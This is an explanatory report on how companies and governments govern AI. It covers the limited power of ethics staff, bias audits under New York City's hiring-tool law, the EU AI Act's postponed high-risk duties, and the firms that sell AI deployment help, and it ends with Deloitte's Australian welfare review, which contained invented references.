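For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Other employees were usually friendly to the ethics workers, but product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch.

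Company targets made this worse. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone find such proof. His team also had three bosses in three months, so he could not learn what earlier staff had tried. Frequent reorganisations especially harmed people who had no formal power and relied on personal contacts.

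Some interviewees found ways around these obstacles. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This works if the fairer product is also the better one, but it helps less when a team should not use AI for a feature at all. Several interviewees had seen such cases.

Others left, including Dave (not his real name), who had started his company's AI ethics work. He expected to be the one to discover a serious fault just before or after a launch, and to then have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work, faced more of this pressure.

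Both studies recruited some participants through other participants, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Some of those who refused may have had worse stories. The interviews are good evidence of how ethics staff lose arguments, but not of how often this happens.

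### What has changed since 2019

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Earlier research found that many developers had hardly thought about fairness or transparency, but this is no longer true of most groups studied. The best evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which can't be explained by Vaast choosing more interested people the second time.

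The finding that responsible AI depends on volunteers is partly out of date. Studies since 2023 describe engineers, designers and policy analysts in dedicated roles, and some companies now test for fairness routinely. Some companies also count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, which addresses one of the complaints from 2019. But the new roles are often insecure, and the teams remain small compared with product teams.

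More than 120 of the 161 studies report that staff lack the knowledge to do the work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it low priority. These counts cover all the years, but recent studies show that both of these older findings still hold. In 2025 Cinca and colleagues found that people who wanted to use fairness software still did not understand the difference between its main measures, and Smith and colleagues found that short deadlines led to superficial checks for bias. Generative AI has made the work harder, because a model that can write almost anything has no fixed set of outputs to test.

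The review also shows where evidence is thin. About 130 of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so they report people's own accounts of their work more often than direct observations of it.

### Six tasks and the knowledge they need

"Lack of knowledge" can mean many things, because responsible AI involves several jobs. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, analysed job descriptions it collected from January to July 2026. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The responsibilities of these types overlap, so two departments may do the same check, or each may leave it to the other. An organisation can reduce this confusion by dividing the work into tasks. The table shows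 six of them.

| Task | Knowledge it needs most | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the inventory | Operational: which tools staff really use | Technical: spotting AI inside other software |
| Translating law into tests | Legal and technical: what the law requires and which measurement fits it | Operational: how the system affects the final decision |
| Buying from suppliers | Legal: rights to information, testing and notice of changes | Technical: judging the supplier's evidence |
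| Deciding thresholds | Operational: what each kind of mistake costs and how many alerts staff can handle | Technical: error rates at each setting |
| Training users | Operational: how people do the job and where they may trust the system too much | Technical: the system's known faults |
| Running an incident | Technical and operational: finding the cause, stopping the system and working without it | Legal: whom to notify, and when |

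The person who keeps the AI inventory needs contacts in every department, because they can only record the systems that somebody mentions. Gu, a security chief at the health company Haleon, says in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that AI usually arrives through an ordinary request, such as a legal team that wants to review contracts faster. Houlihan, in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, recommends linking each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and the evidence for its approval.

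Translating law into tests is the task one specialist is least able to do alone. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and that 300 of the men and 250 of the women are qualified. A screening tool shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, which gives 240 men and 200 women. The tool is fair by one common measure, equal opportunity, because qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. It may still be unfair by another measure, disparate impact, because it shortlists 48% of all the men but only 40% of all the women.

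An engineer can calculate both results in minutes, but a lawyer has to say which one matters under the law, and the hiring department has to define "qualified". Ali and colleagues describe engineers who asked their ethics colleagues for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, and found that often nobody could give them one.

### Where the staff sit and how employers find them

IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents. About 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance. Half of the people doing this work were in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. But IAPP found no clear best practice for where to place an AI governance team, and companies often split the work between privacy, legal, security and risk management.

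Organisations usually start by giving the work to existing staff and hire senior managers later, often from privacy roles. Large companies can divide the work among specialists, but small ones look for one person who understands AI, risk and law. IAPP's summary reports that 23.5% of respondents had difficulty finding qualified people, while a chart in the same report gives the figure as 31%. Both figures are well below the 49% who said their organisation did not understand the technology, a problem that hiring one expert would do little to solve.

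IAPP sells training and certificates, and its co-author, Credo AI, sells governance software, so both benefit if employers see a skills gap. IAPP's members are mostly privacy specialists, which probably inflates the share of AI governance that the survey finds in privacy and legal teams. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, AI governance was most often located in information security.

There is less information about team size. IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), based on a newer survey of more than 600 people, leaves team sizes and recruitment to separate publications. Figures for privacy teams give some idea of capacity. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, about 54% of respondents had taken on AI governance (68% of the 80% who had taken on duties beyond privacy). ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team had shrunk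 from eight people to five in a year. Its respondents were more likely to report a shortage of technical staff (47%) than of legal and compliance staff (37%). Many companies may therefore be giving AI governance to small privacy teams that are short of technical staff.

New AI leadership roles have not settled who is in charge. JD Supra's *The State of AI* reports that 38.5% of organisations in a 2026 survey of executives had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security, but that accountability for AI governance remains unsettled.

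### One central team or many local ones

Companies disagree about whether a central team should do this work or whether each business unit should look after its own systems.

The case for a central team is that work shared by everyone is easily neglected. Rakova and colleagues found in interviews that departments often left responsible AI work undone because nobody knew whose job it was. Local staff also depend on the product managers whose plans they may need to oppose. AstraZeneca's experience also supports a central team, since its independent units had different ideas of risk and nobody had a full list of systems. Surveys link clear ownership to stronger programmes, but the owner can be a manager in a business unit, so this is not evidence for a central team in particular.

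A director at a large technology company gave Ali and colleagues the opposite view. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence in local reviews seems misplaced. But he was right that small teams cannot check everything. If a company launches 600 changes a month and five central reviewers can each check 20, they will review one in six.

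Local staff also know things a central team doesn't. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed say that general guidelines and tools are too abstract for the people who have to use them. A fairness test for a loan model, for example, is little help to a team building a chatbot. Rakova and colleagues found that some of the more advanced organisations had spread accountability across product teams and built it into their normal procedures.

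AstraZeneca combined the two approaches. Its units ran their own governance, while a central board reviewed high-risk uses and a central service gave advice. In the example of 600 launches, if 60 were high-risk, the five reviewers could check all 60 and still have time to spot-check 40 others. This depends on the product teams classifying their launches honestly, which is one reason for the spot checks.

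The evidence does not show which arrangement prevents more harm. Deng and colleagues found that only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments, so the arguments rest mainly on what staff say about their own employers. But reviewers in either arrangement need the power to stop a launch. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups recommended a veto that other business considerations could not override. If Dave's company had given a review board that power, he could have taken a serious fault to it instead of having to choose between keeping quiet and becoming a whistleblower.

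## Two laws that require checks

Ethics staff should find it easier to get time and money for a check that the law requires. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. When researchers looked at 391 employers, though, they found audits from only 18, and state auditors later called the city's enforcement ineffective. The European Union's AI Act covers much more, including staff training, human oversight and incident reports. But in July 2026, lawmakers postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Both laws rely heavily on companies to decide whether the rules apply to them.

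### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers automated employment decision tools, which might score CVs or rank people for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

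The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. If the tool scores candidates without shortlisting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

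The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The screening tool in the earlier example, which shortlisted 48% of the men and 40% of the women, has a ratio of 0.83 and would pass this rule.

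Small samples make the ratio unreliable. With 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 40% against 28% about one time in 14, even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

The result also depends on whether the auditor combines different jobs. In this invented example, women do worse than men in both jobs but better overall, because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get.

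| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 60 of 100 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Manager | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends measuring the ratio for each position. It notes that the city's own worked example appears to merge all the data, even from different employers. An employer new to a tool can therefore post an audit based entirely on other companies' applicants. Such an audit provides no local validation, and results from elsewhere can differ greatly from a deployer's own, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

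The rules leave other choices to the auditor, whom the employer or the tool's supplier pays. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes among these how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups among the problems they encountered. They work for an audit firm that built software to automate these audits, so they have first-hand experience of the problems but also a commercial interest in automated audits.

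### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool at all, and others may have used one in a way the law does not cover. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

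The law does not apply if an employer bases 30% of its decision on a tool's score, 35% on an interview and 35% on work experience, but it does if those weights are 40%, 30% and 30%. Applicants can't see these weights, and many recruiters probably couldn't state their own. One commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the city's page for the draft rules, asked the department to narrow the law further by removing "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition.

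Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law. The 18 employers could be nearly all of those the law covered or a small fraction.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools before publishing anything. Some employers may also have decided that the law didn't cover them because their tools had low ratios, such as 0.70.

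### The state's audit of the city

Unlike students, the city can demand answers, so it should have been able to find out which employers the law covered. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office examined how well it did this. The audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies.

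*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (RiskTemplate, 2026) reports that the city found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and that state auditors who reviewed the same companies found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed. These were only potential breaches, and one company could account for several, so the figures don't mean that half of the companies broke the law. But they suggest that the city's reviews were a poor guide to who was complying.

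The city had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints can't fill this gap, because applicants who get a standard rejection email often don't know that a tool screened them, so they have no reason to suspect a missing audit.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP committed to adopting most of them. DCI Consulting therefore expects stronger and more structured enforcement. A good test of the reforms would be whether the city now finds breaches at companies that nobody has complained about. Other places have chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

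### What the EU's AI Act requires after launch

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which come in two kinds. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The second is AI in products, such as some medical devices and lifts, that already need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

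An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and gives the dates for hiring tools.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start for hiring tools |
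|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 26 | Deployers | Assign human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs, inform the people affected | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
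| 72 | Providers | Follow a plan for monitoring the system after sale | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers, with information from deployers | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Formally 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so a supplier of hiring tools probably has no duty to follow the articles before then.

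### One hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a private supermarket chain with 3,000 job applicants a month buys a tool that scores their applications. The supplier, which is the provider under the Act, first puts the tool on the market in January 2028.

The supplier has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act exempts some tools, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task like converting CVs to a standard format. No exception applies if a system profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal data almost certainly does. The supplier then checks its own compliance, since the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for hiring tools, and registers the tool in a mostly public EU database.

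#### The chain's duties

The chain has to train its recruiters, but the Omnibus made this duty easier to meet. The original Article 4 required companies to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as they could. The new version requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A short course might now be enough even if some recruiters still trusted the scores too much.

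Under Article 26, the chain must follow the supplier's instructions for using the tool and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The oversight requirement is one of the few legal rules that address a complaint made by many ethics workers, that they had responsibility without power. The chain must also tell applicants about the tool. If it uses the tool on existing staff too, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must first inform them and their representatives.

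The chain must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose calls for it. If it keeps them for only six months, and no other law requires longer, an applicant who complains after eight months may find the record of the decision gone.

The chain must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". The Act does not require it to calculate an impact ratio, so its monitoring depends heavily on what the supplier writes in those instructions, and NIST's inquiry found little agreement on monitoring methods. To compare ethnic groups, the chain would need sensitive personal data. The Omnibus now allows deployers to process such data if strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

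The chain does not need to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27, because it is a private company that sells groceries. A public hospital that bought the same tool would need to do the assessment and send the results to the national authority. It would have to describe how and how often it would use the tool, who could be affected and how, who would oversee it, and what would happen if something went wrong. The risk to applicants may be much the same in both places, so the requirement depends more on the type of employer than on the danger.

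#### When something goes wrong

Suppose that an update in spring 2028 makes the tool mark down people with career gaps. The share of women it shortlists falls from 38% to 28%, while the share of men stays at 40%, so the impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.70. A small customer with 20 applicants a month could not distinguish this drop from chance. The supplier could detect it by combining results from all its customers. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, but much of that data has to come from the customers.

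If the chain has reason to think that the tool endangers applicants' rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts. The supplier must report such an incident as soon as it establishes that the tool probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the supplier or, where applicable, the chain becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement across EU countries.

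These deadlines start only when somebody notices an incident. If neither company compares the results for men and women, neither becomes aware of one, and the 15 days never begin. The Act has much stricter rules on reporting known problems than on how hard a deployer must look for them.

#### Tools that escape the rules or enter them by accident

If the supplier put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only if it significantly changed the design after that date. Suppliers often update their AI tools, and they have an incentive to argue that none of the updates is significant. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

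The chain could also take on the supplier's duties without realising it. If its recruiters started using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, that might change the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The chain would then count as the provider under Article 25 and would have to assess, register and monitor the system itself.

### Standards and guidance

The Act's requirements are general, so companies need more detailed standards to know how to meet them. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these. A company that follows a standard may benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

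The standards are late. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission first asked for them by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, they will address consultation comments in the standard's next version, so the first version may contain problems that commenters have already pointed out.

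The first standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It therefore covers organisational work, but on the provider's side. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

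Other standards will take longer. In mid-2026 the drafts on cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) and logging (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*) were both out for consultation, with publication planned for January and May 2027 respectively. If the logging standard then takes three months to gain legal effect, as EN 18286 did, suppliers will have it about three months before the rules for hiring tools begin.

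The Commission's guidance has also been slow. The Act gave it until August 2025 to explain how to report serious incidents, and it published a draft that September. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines, with examples, on which systems are high-risk. A binding template for providers' monitoring plans was due the same day, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance due by 2 September 2027. That guidance will include a template, but suppliers of hiring tools will have only three months to use it before their duties start.

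### Was the delay justified?

Lawmakers explained in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that standards and the national arrangements for supervising companies and checking their systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise says that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the rules take effect. A supplier that designed its logs in 2026 might have had to redesign them when the standard appeared in 2027.

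New York's experience is another argument for waiting. If a law takes effect before anyone can enforce it, companies may learn that they can safely ignore it, and they may still believe this once the authorities are ready.

The delay harms people such as job applicants most. The supermarket chain would screen 48,000 people in the extra 16 months without having to tell them about the tool or give anyone the authority to oversee it. European data protection and discrimination law still apply, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. But applicants who don't know about a tool will find it hard to use those laws. The later date also lets suppliers put more tools on the market that can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as their design doesn't change much.

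Companies that prepared for August 2026 lose out too, because they have paid for work that their competitors can now put off.

Delay is much easier to justify for suppliers' technical duties than for some of the deployers' duties. A company doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that it uses a scoring tool or to name a person who can overrule the tool. Lawmakers could have started these duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. Deployers do need suppliers' instructions to oversee and monitor a system properly, and the duty to supply those instructions has also been postponed. That is a good reason to delay the monitoring duty, but a weak one for delaying the notice to applicants.

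### The US government's rules for its own agencies

The US government has set comparable rules for its own use of AI, with an earlier deadline. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt them or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed results when it contacted 28 agencies shortly after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact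 uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring procedures and an independent review were unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor replied. The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. This may well have been correct for an office assistant, but agencies make that decision themselves. A reporter could see the change because agencies publish their inventories.

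### When companies decide whether the rules apply

New York's experience suggests that a law like this fails without anyone noticing if companies that consider themselves exempt don't have to say so. The city could not distinguish employers that had no covered tool from those that were hiding one.

The EU has avoided part of this problem. Whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which outsiders can read about in the supplier's sales material, while New York's test depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. If a supplier considers a system on the Act's list exempt, it must also document why and register the system in the EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which first proposed the amendments, would have dropped this registration. Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version, calling it crucial for market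 surveillance and public accountability.

But the database will list tools and their suppliers, and only public authorities have to register as users, so nobody will be able to look up which private employers use a given tool. Applicants will depend on the notice that employers must give them, and in New York the students found notices from only 13 of 391 employers. An employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot may not appear in the database, because it would first have to recognise that it had become a provider.

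Some self-classification is unavoidable, since no authority could examine every tool and how every employer uses it. New York City relies on it even within its own government. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a second state audit found the city depends on its agencies to report what AI they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but the record could reflect better reporting, more AI, or both.

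Inspections could make self-classification more reliable. If New York inspected 50 of the 373 silent employers at random and found that 20 used a covered tool without an audit, it could estimate that roughly 100 to 200 of the 373 were breaking the law. It would not need to wait for complaints from applicants who don't know about the tools.

Inspections can also make it cheaper for an employer to comply than to risk a fine. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the employer uses its tool on 250 days a year. The city can fine it up to $1,500 for each day of unlawful use, or about $375,000 a year. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the expected fine is $7,500, and skipping the audit is cheaper. At 10%, the expected fine is $37,500, and the audit is cheaper. The same calculation will apply in the EU from December 2027, and national authorities will need enough staff to inspect employers that have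 reported nothing.

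## Who sells the missing skills

A regional bank that needs to test a chatbot, or an employer that needs to oversee a hiring tool, may have nobody who knows how, but it can hire outside help. In 2026 AI companies and investors committed more than $5 billion to new firms that mainly help clients put AI into use. There is much less evidence of spending on help with governing it. The advisers also need checking. Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate its models, and Accenture also earns money by bringing those models to clients.

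### Ode's engineers and their customers

In May 2026 Anthropic, the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and the bank Goldman Sachs announced a company to bring Claude into other businesses. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts its capital at about $1.5 billion, a figure the Wall Street Journal got from unnamed sources. The company launched in July as Ode with Anthropic. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), its core is engineers from Anthropic and the staff of Fractional AI, an AI services firm. Fractional AI's two co-founders now run Ode.

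Ode sells the work of forward-deployed engineers, who are employed by a supplier but work inside a customer's organisation. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a typical project, in which a small team works with the customer to find where Claude could have the most effect, then engineers build a system for that purpose and support it over the long term. Anthropic's example is a network of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours each day on records, billing codes, insurers' approvals and compliance reviews. The engineers talk to the clinicians and IT staff and build tools that fit the way they already work.

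The example is about saving time, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the practices would find the tools' mistakes. Suppose the network sees 1,000 patients a day and the tool proposes a wrong billing code for 2% of them. Someone has to find the 20 wrong codes among 980 right ones each day, and also know whether clinicians made more or fewer mistakes before the tool. Ode's engineers could easily set up a weekly check of a sample of codes. But the network has to ask for it, preferably before the tool goes live, because the old error rate will be hard to measure afterwards.

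Ode's intended customers are mid-sized companies. Consultancies already build and run advanced AI systems for the largest companies, but Anthropic says community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems lack the staff to do this themselves. This claim helps Anthropic sell Claude, but it is plausible. Independent hospitals, for instance, were far less likely than hospitals in large systems to have tested most of their predictive models.

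Anthropic (2026), in a joint release with the investors, gives two further reasons: expertise is scarce even in sophisticated organisations, and Claude's abilities change "on a monthly or even weekly basis", so customers' systems have to change too. But if Ode's engineers rebuild a system every month, the customer also needs someone to retest it each time.

Some customers may find it hard to refuse Ode's help. Ode's first customers include companies that its investors already own, and together those investors have stakes in hundreds of companies. A chief executive whose owner also owns part of Ode has a reason to find some use for Claude, even if the company should fix its records first. Lichtenberg reports that private-equity owners were already pressing their companies' finance chiefs to adopt AI. But an investor that owns the customer also loses money if the system fails, so it has more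 reason than an ordinary supplier to want one that works.

The choice of model is not entirely open either, because Ode uses Claude where it can and rival models where it can't (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). This is a reasonable way for specialists to work, but a customer that wants to know which model is best for its own cases should ask somebody else to compare them.

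### OpenAI's venture and the consultancies

OpenAI announced a similar business a week after Anthropic did. The OpenAI Deployment Company has more than $4 billion in initial investment from 19 partners, including investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect a company's software). OpenAI owns most of the company and controls it, and has agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro to supply its first 150 or so engineers and deployment specialists (OpenAI, 2026). These staff first study where AI could create the most value for a customer, then choose a few tasks with the customer's managers, and build, test and launch systems for those tasks.

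The investment and consulting firms among the partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and 150 people can't help many of these at once. If each project took three people four months, they could complete 150 projects a year and would need more than 13 years to reach 2,000 businesses. This explains why OpenAI plans to use part of the money to buy more firms, and why both AI companies also rely on consultancies.

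Accenture has gone furthest with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two formed a dedicated business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Anthropic has also planned to put $100 million towards 10,000 forward-deployed engineers. That is $10,000 each, enough for a training course but not a year's salary, so most would presumably work for other firms. There are also reports of a European venture between Anthropic and Hg, a London private-equity firm.

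Some consultancies have ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bain & Company invested in OpenAI's venture in May. In August it joined the top tier of Anthropic's partner network, which requires 1,000 certified staff, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). A consultancy with ties to two suppliers has less reason to favour either, but it still has a reason to recommend AI. And a firm that has paid for 1,000 people to become certified on one product will want to find work for them.

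The training may still be good, but someone can know Claude very well without knowing how to define sepsis, calculate an impact ratio or work out how many alerts a ward can handle. A deployer that hires one of the 30,000 should ask what that person has tested before and in what kind of organisation.

### How much of the demand is for governance

The suppliers' commitments are good evidence of demand for help with deploying AI, because investors seldom put $4 billion into a business they expect to have few customers. A figure for governance is much harder to find. Accenture reported about $2.7 billion in revenue from advanced AI in its financial year to August 2025, out of nearly $70 billion in all. It did not say how much of the advanced AI revenue came from helping clients test, monitor or control their systems. Neither Ode nor OpenAI's venture has announced a separate budget or hiring target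 for such work.

Companies may be paying for governance even though there is no figure for that spending. If an engineer limits a refund assistant to $50 per customer, that is a safeguard, but the supplier will probably bill it as engineering. Some companies hire their own governance staff instead of buying advice. A law can also create demand by a fixed date, or remove it, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules.

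In one of the few counts available, the UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance, meaning checks that a system or programme does what its owner claims. These firms employed about 12,600 people in assurance and added about £1 billion to the economy through it, but only 84 of them specialised in it. The totals therefore depend heavily on how much of the other 440 firms' work counts as assurance. The government also thought the sector could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. This forecast is less certain than the count because it depends on laws and habits that may change, and because it comes from a government that wants the sector to grow.

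Commercial forecasts vary far more. Forrester, a research firm, predicted in 2024 that spending on AI governance software would reach $15.8 billion in 2030. Gartner, a competitor, predicted in early 2026 that spending on AI governance platforms would pass $1 billion by the same year. The forecasts differ by a factor of about 15, though the firms may have counted different products. Both firms sell research to companies in the market they are measuring, and the software suppliers that quote them prefer the larger number, so such forecasts are best treated as sellers' estimates.

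### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In late 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Software applies some of the penalties automatically, and Deloitte's review was an outside check on whether that software followed the law. The department published the review in July 2025.

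Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book, attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including other invented academic works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The judgment concerned "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The Australian Financial Review reported his findings in August.

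The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, through the department's Microsoft cloud account, for part of the analysis. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to return the last instalment of its fee, but did not say that the model had produced the errors. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

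That may be true, because Deloitte had also examined the department's documents and software, and a fault found in the code remains even if a footnote is false. Rudge disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust recommendations from a flawed and originally undisclosed method. His objection is strongest for the legal parts. A reader who wants to know whether a penalty is lawful depends on the report's account of the case law, which was one of the things it got wrong.

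The department could have found the problem quickly. The original list had 141 references and the corrected one had 127. If the 14 that disappeared were all invented, an official who looked up 20 references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes each, the 20 lookups would have taken less than half a day. Deloitte's own reviewers could have done the same check before sending the report.

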